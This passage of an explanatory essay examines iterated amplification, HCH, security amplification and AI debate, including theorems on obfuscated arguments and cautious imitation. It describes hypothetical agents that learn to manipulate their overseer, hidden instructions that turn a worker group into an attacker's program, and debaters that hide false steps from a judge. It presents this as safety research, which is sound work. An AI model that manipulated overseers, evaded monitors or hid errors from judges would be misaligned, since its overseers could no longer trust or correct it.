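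The model makes it too easy for ideas to spread in one respect, because people in HCH answer particular questions and can discard irrelevant replies. Another forum user noted that an idea also has to survive rewording. A pattern of flashing lights that compels viewers to copy it would stop spreading at the first copying mistake, whereas people who half-remember a familiar argument tend to repair it. So the ideas most likely to spread through HCH may be those that look like ordinary reasoning, which are also the hardest to screen out.

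Armstrong describes a similar pressure in a system of realistic size. H asks many copies of an agent for a plan, gives each a different random seed, and stops when she sees a plan she likes. Developers distil this process, so the next agent quickly produces plans she likes. He expects that after a few more rounds the agents will be extremely good at manipulating her. H could reject any agent that looks corrupt, but she would then be selecting for agents that look innocent, and a corrupt agent may be better at looking innocent than an honest one.

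A well-meaning H could also cause the problem herself. She may distrust the people who will do her job in later rounds and ask her assistants which phrases would steer those people the right way. She can even practise on herself. Distillation then produces an agent skilled at manipulation, even though she believed she was doing her duty.

Armstrong thought that developers could easily patch both holes, but he did not trust a method that relies on patching holes until people cannot think of any more. A commenter replied that he had left out corrigibility. Christiano's agents are supposed to keep the user in control, which should count against manipulating her. The commenter added that this works only if H is corrigible too, so it would fail if H were a religious fanatic. Another commenter, who worked on amplification experiments, hoped that people could inspect a network of human-sized tasks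 and find where things went wrong, though distillation would make this messier.

Searching for useful programs is a second way that harmful aims could enter the system. Suppose people in the system want to forecast the stock market. They try many short programs on past data and keep the one that predicts best. In one of Christiano's examples, the winning program fills in a large table of numbers subject to a set of constraints and reads its forecast from one corner. It predicts well, but no one knows what the rest of the table means. A more powerful search might return a program with aims of its own, which predicts well because good predictions keep it in use. Christiano was much more worried about opaque programs that work than about agents that design other agents, because a designer at least has reasons for trusting the new design, and the overseer can examine them.

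His proposed protection is a property called ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has it if she is better informed than any somewhat simpler computation, so that a plan to trick her would give the computation no expected advantage. Christiano defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's, and 𝔼² for those that one could reasonably ascribe to the computation. The overseer's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

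𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Whatever the observer learns about both sets of beliefs, her best estimate of X is what she expects the overseer to believe. If the overseer gives a 20% chance of rain and the computation gives 70%, the observer says 20%. This means she trusts the computation not to trick the overseer, and she could be wrong.

If HCH is universal in this sense, it might be able to check its own work for malice. As Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter, a procedure called Filter reads the record of an HCH computation, finds the best argument that something in it is malicious, and checks whether that argument holds up. Filtered-HCH runs Filter on its own work and returns a blank symbol if the work fails. Filter runs the check three times and takes the majority answer. Voting works far better here than it does for long plans, because the question is yes or no.

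If a computation turns malicious with probability ε and a check takes k times as much work, each check fails with probability about kε, and a majority of three independent checks fails with probability about 3(kε)². If ε is 10⁻⁴ and k is 10, the result is about three in a million, far below ε. If k is 100, it is about three in ten thousand, which is worse than ε. The calculation also depends on malice arising by chance, independently in each check, but an idea that spreads because people find it convincing may convince all three groups of checkers.

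For this harder case, Christiano hoped that only part of the computation could be malicious, since it consists of benign people doing small tasks, and that a filter too small to be malicious itself could detect that part. Shah wrote that he did not really understand this argument and wanted a concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise on top of HCH. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out a further gap. A model might contain the stored results of an earlier search for ways to betray its users. Such a model no longer performs the search and, on this definition, may have no beliefs for the overseer to discover, so she would have to understand everything that happened in training.

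This thought experiment weakens the induction more than the others do, because it describes how a harmful goal could arise from ordinary human habits alone. Christiano's remedy depends on universality, and he thought none of the practical designs he listed would plausibly have it without additional mechanisms. But nobody knows how strong the selection would be. A tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people is an idealisation, and a system with a few thousand consultations per question might offer too few opportunities for selection among ideas.

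### Copies that are nearly exact

In a working system, most of the "people" would be machine imitations of people, which Yudkowsky found the most interesting part of the scheme. If someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, she can run it to check that it solves cubes, but she can't as easily check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because the program would contain only what the programmer would have put there.

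How safe an inexact imitation is depends on the kind of error. If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, Yudkowsky thinks it very unlikely to hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver. If developers know only that the copy's outputs are numerically close to the original's, he expects the protection to vanish quickly, since a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. If they know only that people cannot tell the copy from a human, the copy could still make harmful additions that people cannot detect.

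He also argued that imitating a mind exactly is harder than outperforming it. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI would therefore need abilities beyond a person's to stand in for that person over a whole day and stay decent while working inside an enormous bureaucracy. To build an aligned AI, developers would be relying on a powerful one that they do not yet know how to align.

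One way around this was to train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and to test them against real people whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take. In his example, a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only a billion messages out of a quadrillion, or one in a million. To make room for them, it has to put about 0.0001% too little probability on what people actually write. Each real answer therefore lowers its odds relative to an honest predictor only slightly. The odds fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7, after a million tests, and by a factor of about 1,100 after seven million. Allowing for dishonest predictors that get lucky, he arrived at 14 million tests. Each test takes a person one day, so one person would need about 38,000 years of daily work to complete them.

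Christiano's best guess was that better mathematics could reduce this to a fixed number of tests per bad predictor, under plausible assumptions. By then he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless.

Yudkowsky summed up what would change his mind in a set of conditions. Let D be the amount of error that the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with at most that much error. A DD-imitation is a copy, again with error D, of an amplified system that is itself made of D-imitations. He would take a practical interest in amplification if he believed all of the following:

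- Developers can build AIs that learn both kinds of imitation before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
- Together the imitations are capable enough to carry out a pivotal act, an action large enough to secure the world against dangerous AI, and the good intentions of the parts govern the whole.
- Developers can obtain faithful imitations, either from a single AI that they trust or from many that they do not, without needing far more than a hundred trustworthy people or slowing the system down much more than twentyfold.

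He asked why developers who already had a single AI they could trust with the imitation shouldn't align a powerful AI directly, using whatever made the first one trustworthy.

Repeated rounds put the most strain on the second condition. A D-imitation copies a human, a DD-imitation copies a group of those copies, and the next round copies a group of DD-imitations. If every copy is a little less capable than its original, later systems are less competent but remain benign. But if each copy can contain a few answers that serve another purpose, later rounds may reproduce those answers and add more. The size of D does not determine which happens, and formal bounds on imitation have to specify what kind of error they limit.

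Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He wants imperfect copies that make plenty of mistakes but do no harmful optimisation. A smarter overseer would look inside the agent during training, with enough insight into its reasoning to recognise an action with a hidden purpose. He would also use other techniques to search for inputs on which the agent might behave badly. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either part was impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed. He also thought that rival approaches to alignment faced most of the same difficulties. Yudkowsky's objection therefore defeats a scheme that depends on accurate copies for safety, but Christiano's depends on an overseer who can see what an agent is doing and who is herself made of earlier copies.

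## Whether breaking up questions protects against harmful inputs

An overseer made of copies of a person has that person's weaknesses. Almost anyone will behave badly on some inputs, such as a threat, a clever false argument, or text so strange that nobody would respond to it sensibly. An agent that imitates people well will probably behave badly on the same inputs. Christiano calls such an input an attack, meaning a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to.

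Voting does not help against attacks, because copies who read the same harmful argument will probably all agree with it. Attacks can arise without a human author, because when developers train a strong system to win human approval, the search for high scores tends to find the inputs on which human judgment is least reasonable. Stronger systems search more thoroughly, so a weakness that did no harm in early rounds can matter later.

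In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy called security amplification. It uses copies of a system that fails on some inputs to build a new system for which such inputs are much harder to find. He cared more about how hard bad inputs are to find than about how many exist, because an input that nobody can find is unlikely to do harm in practice.

### Splitting questions until they are safe

In this argument, every question has a complexity, k. A group answers a complex question by repeatedly splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches foundational questions, which are too simple to divide. Let k⁰ be the complexity of these foundational questions and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, a person can safely answer any foundational question. An input at or above kᴬ might corrupt someone who read all of it, but the group splits it into pieces below kᴬ,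 which are safe. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on a member.

Developers can then build a group out of groups. Suppose, for example, that kᴬ is 30 and that splitting always lowers complexity by at least 4. The first group withstands every input below 34, because its members only see pieces below 30. A group of those groups withstands every input below 38, and after ten rounds the limit is 70. If each extra point of complexity makes an attack twice as hard to find, ten rounds make it about a trillion times harder.

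Christiano lists five things that this plan needs:

- a procedure for breaking questions down;
- a suitable definition of complexity;
- an argument that the procedure splits every question above the foundational level into strictly simpler ones;
- an argument that all questions below that level are safe;
- an argument that the group behaves corrigibly as long as its members do.

His definition of complexity was provisional, and he was sure that a better one existed. He imagined being asked to pick a question at random, by any method that is not actively evil. If μ(Q) is the probability that he picks question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q). In base 2, a question he would pick one time in a thousand has a complexity of about 10, and one he would pick one time in a billion, about 30.

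Half the time, he picks by imagining some other random question and choosing one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. This makes common subquestions simple. "When did this happen?" comes up when people ask whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, and also when they ask whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion Q′ is at least

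μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) × Σ μ(Qᵢ),

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to Q′. With N at 16, if a hundred equally likely questions lead to Q′, it is at least three times as likely as any one of them, and so it is simpler. If only ten do, the formula guarantees nothing. Christiano's condition is that nobody should have a reasonable chance of guessing the original question from the subquestion. With N at 16, this means leaving out about five bits of information about where the subquestion came from. A subquestion can also be simpler without meeting this condition, if he would often pick it by one of his other methods.

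Developers could test whether simple questions are safe. One person producing a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to produce 100 million. Christiano guessed that a deliberate search would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random picking, which would shorten the job to five years at most and possibly to under three weeks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he did not know where in between attacks would begin. On his scale those numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100, so kᴬ could be almost anywhere in a very wide range.

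Even if every piece is safe, the group may not be corrigible. Christiano worried that persuasive ideas could spread through a large group, and also that workers could start a harmful search by accident. For example, one worker asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The second question starts a search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be wrong, even though both questions sound innocent. The highest-scoring plan could involve keeping the user from interfering.

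Christiano would have the second worker ask what she should do, given her best guess about the user's values. She could then decide to find out more, or reject a plan because it takes control away from the user. Wei Dai and William Saunders, who had both followed Christiano's work closely, misread this example when he first gave it. Christiano concluded that workers need to be sensible and also understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, but he admitted he did not know exactly what to tell them.

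### Workers who never read the whole text

If the person who splits up a question reads the whole input first, she is exposed to the attack. Christiano proposed meta-execution to avoid this. Each worker receives a short message in which pointers stand for everything else. A pointer is a label for content the worker has not read, and she can pass it on or ask other workers about it without looking at that content.

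In Christiano's example, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. Under meta-execution, a worker learns only that there is a string of characters, X. She has other workers group the characters into words, which gives her a sentence made of a list of words, Y. For each word, one worker has seen only that word and can answer questions about it. Other workers then determine that the phrase describes someone who lacks a certain property, that the property is doing a certain activity, and that the activity is a card game. The group works out what the phrase means without any member reading the whole phrase.

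The attacker controls the text, but the workers choose how to describe it to one another and can vary their descriptions at random. To succeed, the attacker has to create a situation in which the workers are likely to produce the dangerous phrase themselves. Over a long computation, the phrase may still appear by chance, and Christiano would use voting to handle those cases.

Handling a thousand-word message one word at a time would be extremely slow. Christiano proposes spreading the work over rounds. An agent trained in earlier rounds can take in whole sentences because the process that trained it had already handled sentences word by word.

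Breaking up questions protects best against attacks that depend on exact wording. An argument whose content is misleading is harder to deal with, because somebody eventually has to judge it. A worker could judge it more abstractly by asking whether conclusion R follows from premises P and Q when all three are pointers. She could also review a record of how she became convinced and ask whether those steps should have convinced her.

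Christiano saw how this might fail. An argument could convince her, convince her again when she reviewed her reasoning, and again when she reviewed the review. More rounds would not remove it, so every later system would be at most as secure as that argument was hard to find. He had trouble thinking of a plausible example, and he was not certain that an argument that survived so much review should count as unreasonable.

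A person also cannot split some judgments into smaller questions. She may answer within twenty seconds and be unable to explain why. Most such answers may be sound, but a thought experiment about torture in a simulated world might upset her so much that she answers irrationally. An attacker could try to make the whole decision depend on a question like that.

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work."

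### Putting an attack back together

When Christiano offered a prize for criticisms of his approach, one entrant argued that meta-execution protects the individual workers but leaves the group vulnerable. His argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules and can carry out any computation. In meta-execution, one pointer could refer to the contents of the tape and another to the current position on it. A worker would only have to look at one symbol and say what to write next. If an attacker can get the workers to treat his text as a program, the group will run it, even though each worker sees only individual symbols.

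Suppose a message includes a request to join up the first letters of its lines and follow the instruction they spell. One worker lists the letters, another divides them into words, and a third carries out the instruction. The third may think the instruction came from the user.

The entrant accepted that a group might be able to run any program in principle and still not let an outsider choose which one. But computer systems tend to acquire this ability easily, and he suspected that any group capable of answering general questions would have it. He compared the danger to return-oriented programming, a technique for breaking into computers. The attacker gains limited control over the order in which a program runs and uses it to string together pieces of code that were already there.

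Saunders suggested adding that developers may have to accept that harmful inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find or rarely succeed. But a worker who sees very little of a question is less able to notice a harmful input, so splitting up questions may make the group less safe even if it makes each worker safer.

Splitting could still help despite this objection, since security amplification is only meant to make attacks harder, and a program that still works after being cut up and described by strangers is presumably harder to write than a persuasive paragraph. But attacks are also supposed to get harder with every round, and the objection casts doubt on that. If one program works however finely the workers divide the text, further rounds add no protection against it.

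### What a fragment leaves out

Breaking up questions also reduces ability, as in Dai's example of translation. A person who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one, but she cannot inspect that knowledge or divide it among helpers. She can use it only by reading the sentence. For example, a translator who reads "il pleut des cordes" will write "it's pouring", while a group whose members each have one word and a dictionary may produce "it rains ropes".

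Christiano accepted this loss and still proposed splitting the tasks. This in effect replaces the human overseer with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, the agent may know no French and just recommend a dictionary.

He hoped that this overseer would still be universal, meaning that enough copies of it working together could become arbitrarily capable. (His later term, ascription universality, is about whether an overseer is better informed than the computations she oversees.) A universal group could still lack particular facts and skills but learn to get them from the outside world, for instance by consulting people who speak French. In principle, a giant table of human answers to simple questions would then support any amount of reasoning, as long as the group consulted it often enough.

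Nobody has found such a table or shown that one exists. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, the odds were about 50/50 that it would rely on an explicit core of reasoning that people understood rather than a messy one learned from humans.

Dai argued that corrigibility may be like French, in that a person may be able to use her sense of how to be helpful, and how to leave someone else in control, only on whole requests. She pictures who is asking, works out what they mean, and considers what they would object to. Suppose a user writes, "Do whatever it takes to get my mother's bills paid this month." Most readers would know that this does not include forging the mother's signature. A worker who sees only the fragment "list ways to get money by Friday" has much less reason to rule out forgery. Dai expected an overseer trained on fragments to read language too literally, often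 without noticing that a sentence had more than one meaning.

Such an overseer could try to learn about people from books, recordings or conversations. Dai doubted this approach, first because workers trained on fragments would add so little of their own that developers might as well train an ordinary model on the same material. Learning from outsiders also raises the original problem again, because long conversations could corrupt the person being consulted, while short ones would leave out most of what she knows. He saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

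Smaller pieces of a question are safer for the worker but harder for her to understand, and both effects can have the same cause. Under Christiano's definition of complexity, one way to simplify a subquestion is to leave out so much that nobody can guess the original question from it. A worker who cannot guess the original question often cannot tell what the user needs.

Christiano replied that Dai was asking too much of the word "corrigible". In one example they discussed, a user asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks into her bank without knowing that she would object. Christiano regards this as incompetence, but he would call the AI incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it knew she would stop it. He wanted a core that never works against correction and that gets better at modelling users as it grows. Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood the term. Christiano called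 the post a reasonable response to what he had published and a reasonable, though not decisive, objection to his current thinking.

Christiano agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguity. Dai pointed out that until it could, the system would have to stick to mechanical tasks or risk mistakes like the one with the bank. He also asked why developers would need people at all if the workers were "human transistors" who could not use their own understanding of others. Christiano answered that people can do more with a small input than hand-written code can, and that amplification could speed up a method that was safe but hopelessly slow.

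Dai also thought developers would have to choose between a system that splits tasks finely enough to be aligned and one that performs as well as its rivals. Christiano said he was trying to match particular training methods, and that learning from humans who might be a source of harm was a separate problem. That narrows what he has to prove, but a company whose system reads whole sentences would still have the better translator. His distinction between motive and skill answers the charge that a literal-minded system must be malign. But it does not explain how workers who see only fragments would recognise that a plan takes control away from the user, which his scheme needs them to do from the start.

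### Pieces that cannot conspire

By the mid-2020s, researchers rarely discussed security amplification under that name. One forum user who searched for it found a single passing mention in three years. Work on rare harmful inputs continued in other forms, some of it at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, start from a scheme in which a group of AI models, called a "catastrophe detector", checks whether another model's outputs are suspicious. One training process searches for inputs that set off the detector, while another trains the model not to set it off.

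The scheme searches for harmful inputs, so the model can still read whole documents. But a persuasive output could also fool a detector made of models, and a search can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. ARC therefore wants to estimate how often a network will fail by breaking it into parts and analysing how it works.

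That raises a problem similar to the one with fragments of text. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's own view about a year after ARC adopted this approach, considers checking a network one neuron at a time. Every check would pass because no single neuron can be deceptive, but the method would still fail because deception depends on how the neurons interact. The post concludes that each piece must be benign by itself and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. In practice, it suggests that the pieces should be simple and independent.

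The post illustrates independence with a problem about prime factors. The task is to estimate the balance between numbers with an even count of prime factors and numbers with an odd count, among all numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose someone checks a thousand numbers and finds that 520 have an even count and 480 an odd count. Ordinary sampling would extend this 4-point lead to the whole billion. The post's method assumes that the unchecked numbers are evenly balanced and that one number gives no information about another, so the estimated lead shrinks to 40 in a billion. According to the post, this estimate could be terrible if the numbers are in fact related.

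The post is about analysing networks, so it applies to meta-execution only by analogy, but the analogy reveals a gap in security amplification. Keeping every piece below kᴬ makes the pieces simple and, if Christiano is right, individually benign, but it does not make them independent. The fragments of a manipulative letter all come from the same author, who can arrange them so that harmless answers combine into a harmful one. This can happen even if the workers don't conspire or know about one another. Because the workers are copies of one person, an author who can predict how one of them will describe a fragment can probably predict how the others will.

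Breaking that link would require changing how the workers handle the text. They could describe it in ways its author cannot predict, as Christiano suggested, but a useful description has to keep the text's meaning, and an attack may depend on that meaning. A worker could instead read enough of the letter to see what its author was doing, but that would expose her to the attack.

Even a perfect method of splitting up questions would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human. Christiano said in 2016 that training adds others, which developers would have to deal with separately. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that because nobody understands why a neural network works, "we have no idea" which changes to its inputs might make it stop working. ARC's most ambitious goals include explaining how trained networks behave. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before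 broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

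## Mathematical results on decomposition, debate and imitation

Researchers have proved theorems about parts of Christiano's induction, which he did not present as a proof. The theorems on decomposition and debate apply to amplification, and those on imitation apply to distillation.

### What a person can settle with perfect helpers

Suppose two players take turns choosing left or right. The game lasts three moves, so the first player also makes the last one. A person can tell who has won by looking at the final position, and she wants to know whether the first player can force a win. The table gives the first player's result for each of the eight endings.

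| First move | Opponent's reply | Last move left | Last move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Loss | Win |
| Left | Right | Loss | Loss |
| Right | Left | Win | Loss |
| Right | Right | Loss | Win |

If the first player starts with left, the opponent replies right and wins. If he starts with right, he has a winning last move against either reply, so the answer is yes.

The person can find this out without studying the whole table. She asks two helpers, one for each first move, whether the first player can still force a win, and she says yes if either of them does. Each helper asks two more about the opponent's replies and says yes only if both do. Those four each ask two more about the first player's last move and say yes if either does. The eight helpers at the bottom look at one ending each. Fifteen people take part, and none of them does more than combine two answers or look at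 one ending. Each person's job would be no harder in a game of forty moves, which has about a trillion endings.

Each round of amplification adds a level to this tree, as the alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). A tree forty levels deep would therefore take about forty rounds.

Debate gets the same answer from a single path through the tree. Alice claims that the first player can force a win, Bob denies it, and they play the game. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true, and the person only has to look at one ending.

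Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve problems in the class P by itself, and problems in the class NP if it only has to check an answer that someone else supplies. Each further move in the debate takes it one level higher in the hierarchy of classes that begins with P and NP. If the number of moves can also grow polynomially, optimal debaters and a suitable judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The tree of perfect helpers reaches PSPACE too, because it can work out who wins any such debate.

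Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows there are only 10 above 50, so he challenges that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After at most seven divisions they reach a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks it and finds it is 7 × 13. For the primes up to a trillion, forty divisions would be enough.

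The judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made of simple yes-or-no steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a calculation of s steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps.

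These results support the claim in Christiano's induction that consultation can add a great deal of ability. They give much less support to the premise that H and her benign helpers acquire no aims of their own, because the proofs assume helpers who answer correctly, or debaters who play optimally, and a judge who is always right about the smallest questions. Benign helpers can make mistakes, and in the three-move game a wrong report about either of two particular endings reverses the final answer. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and treat whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question.

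*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a 2026 paper, points out that the debate theorems make correct judging feasible but do not cover hidden objectives that a debater pursues within the rules. An honest debater could give a correct answer and still use the transcript to disclose information that it should have kept private.

### A thousand steps with one mistake

In the primes example, Bob has to know the correct count for every range that Alice names, but real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) how a dishonest debater can exploit this limit by building an argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true and neither side can find the false one. They called this an obfuscated argument.

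Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, though nobody has found them. The honest debater can prove that the number has such factors with a test that does not require finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of the two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to make a real debate fail, because a judge might notice that the second argument relies on a much harder problem. They were more worried about physics questions, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones.

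A general recipe produces these arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. Otherwise, only the first claim is false. The debater then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

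Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error, and she must check 950 to have a 95% chance. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, checking 100 steps without finding a problem raises her confidence that it is sound only from 50% to about 53%. She also has to be extremely accurate, because if she wrongly rejects one good step in a hundred, a full check will turn up about ten apparent errors whether or not the argument is sound.

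The honest debater can't help her much, because he can truthfully say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and that one of them is. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. After years of working on physics problems, the honest debater may sense that his opponent's approach is suspicious, but he may not be able to justify this to someone without that experience.

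A trained checker could read all 1,000 steps, but a tree that splits in two thirty times has about a billion steps at the bottom. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only what they can verify with the debaters' own computing power. In complexity theory terms, the problems debate can solve shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which a checker, who may use random choices, can verify a supplied proof of manageable length.

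Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent for amplification is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, people can't always tell whether it split the question badly and reached a wrong answer or split it well and reached a right one. This can happen even if H and her agent are both benign, in which case the result is a mistake. It becomes a safety problem if an agent in the tree is malign, or if H relies on the same kind of tree to search its own work for malice, as Christiano hoped to do with Filter.

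Some arguments are easier to check because a single mistake can't make their conclusion false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, a judge who checks 30 steps at random will find an error at least about 96% of the time. Later work on debate relies on arguments like these.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

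One way to avoid obfuscation is to make debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce even when a version that AI systems can check is short. For example, if the length of the human-checkable version grows with the square of the AI-checkable one, 100,000 steps become 10 billion.

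*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursive method but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them but does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until the questions are small enough for a human to judge. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

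In the 1,000-step case, Bob can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either. If she picks a step at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the remaining one. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

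The same freedom lets a dishonest Bob undermine a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion follows from ten true subclaims and needs every one. Bob says the conclusion is only 20% likely, an error of 80 percentage points. He can justify this by giving each subclaim a 92% probability and saying that at most one is false, since ten chances of 8% add up to 80%. Alice can now point only to an error of 8 points in any one subclaim. In the next round Bob can spread that error over ten more subclaims, leaving 0.8 points in each.

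Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then, however the errors combine, they must satisfy

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number. If ρ is 2, Bob's error of 80 points about the conclusion requires an error of at least 40 points about some subclaim, then at least 20 in the next round and 10 in the one after. Alice can still find errors of that size. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ from round to round, so that what she wins when she catches Bob outweighs her earlier losses.

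Their example of a stable argument is a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A mathematical proof of 1,000 steps is far less stable, since a 1% chance of error in each step could make it certain that some step is wrong.

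The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subquestion and has a stable way of splitting the problem. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold down her average score, whether or not her argument is stable. For example, with ρ at 2 and three levels of splitting, an honest Alice can score at least 0.0625 on average. If she answers correctly only 60% of the time, a good enough Bob can hold her to about 0.0375, plus a small error. Developers could therefore tell from her average score whether training had worked. A true but unstable argument may lose, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

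Each extra subclaim in a round makes the bound on Bob's size about eight times larger, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. More importantly, the theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists but does not give a practical way to find him. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is good enough. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the human is right about the smallest ones. Systematic human errors and information hidden in the subclaims remain open problems.

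The theorem also needed a correction. According to a July 2026 revision, the original proof failed because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and are now among the paper's authors.

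Prover-estimator debate strengthens the case that an overseer can get correct answers from helpers she doesn't trust, at least for stable arguments. In Christiano's scheme, this would help H produce sound ratings for the next agent. It does not show that an agent trained on those ratings will be benign on inputs unlike its training data.

### Imitators that ask when they are unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies how the trained agent itself behaves. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed a world that restarts after each attempt, like a driving game that gives the player a new car after every crash. This paper's result allows for a world that never restarts, where one bad action can change everything that follows.

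Their imitator starts with a large collection of models of the human. Each model has a weight, which grows when the model predicts the human's actions better than the others do. At each step, the imitator considers only the models with substantial weight and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human what to do.

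Suppose the imitator has to approve or reject an invoice. One model gives approval 90% and rejection 10%, and another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves with probability 60%, rejects with probability 10%, and asks the human with the remaining 30%. Now suppose that a malign model, after predicting the human perfectly for months, predicts that she will send the company's money to a stranger. If an accurate model in the group gives this no chance, the minimum is zero and the imitator can't send the money without asking. It asks the human, she refuses, and the malign model loses its weight. In a majority vote, several malign models could have outvoted the accurate one.

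How often the imitator has to ask depends on a threshold, α, that decides which models it takes seriously. A model counts if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Let w be the initial weight of the correct model and |𝒜| the number of possible actions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then over the imitator's whole lifetime

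expected sum of θ³ ≤ |𝒜| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely. The chance that the correct model ever drops out of the group is at most α/w.

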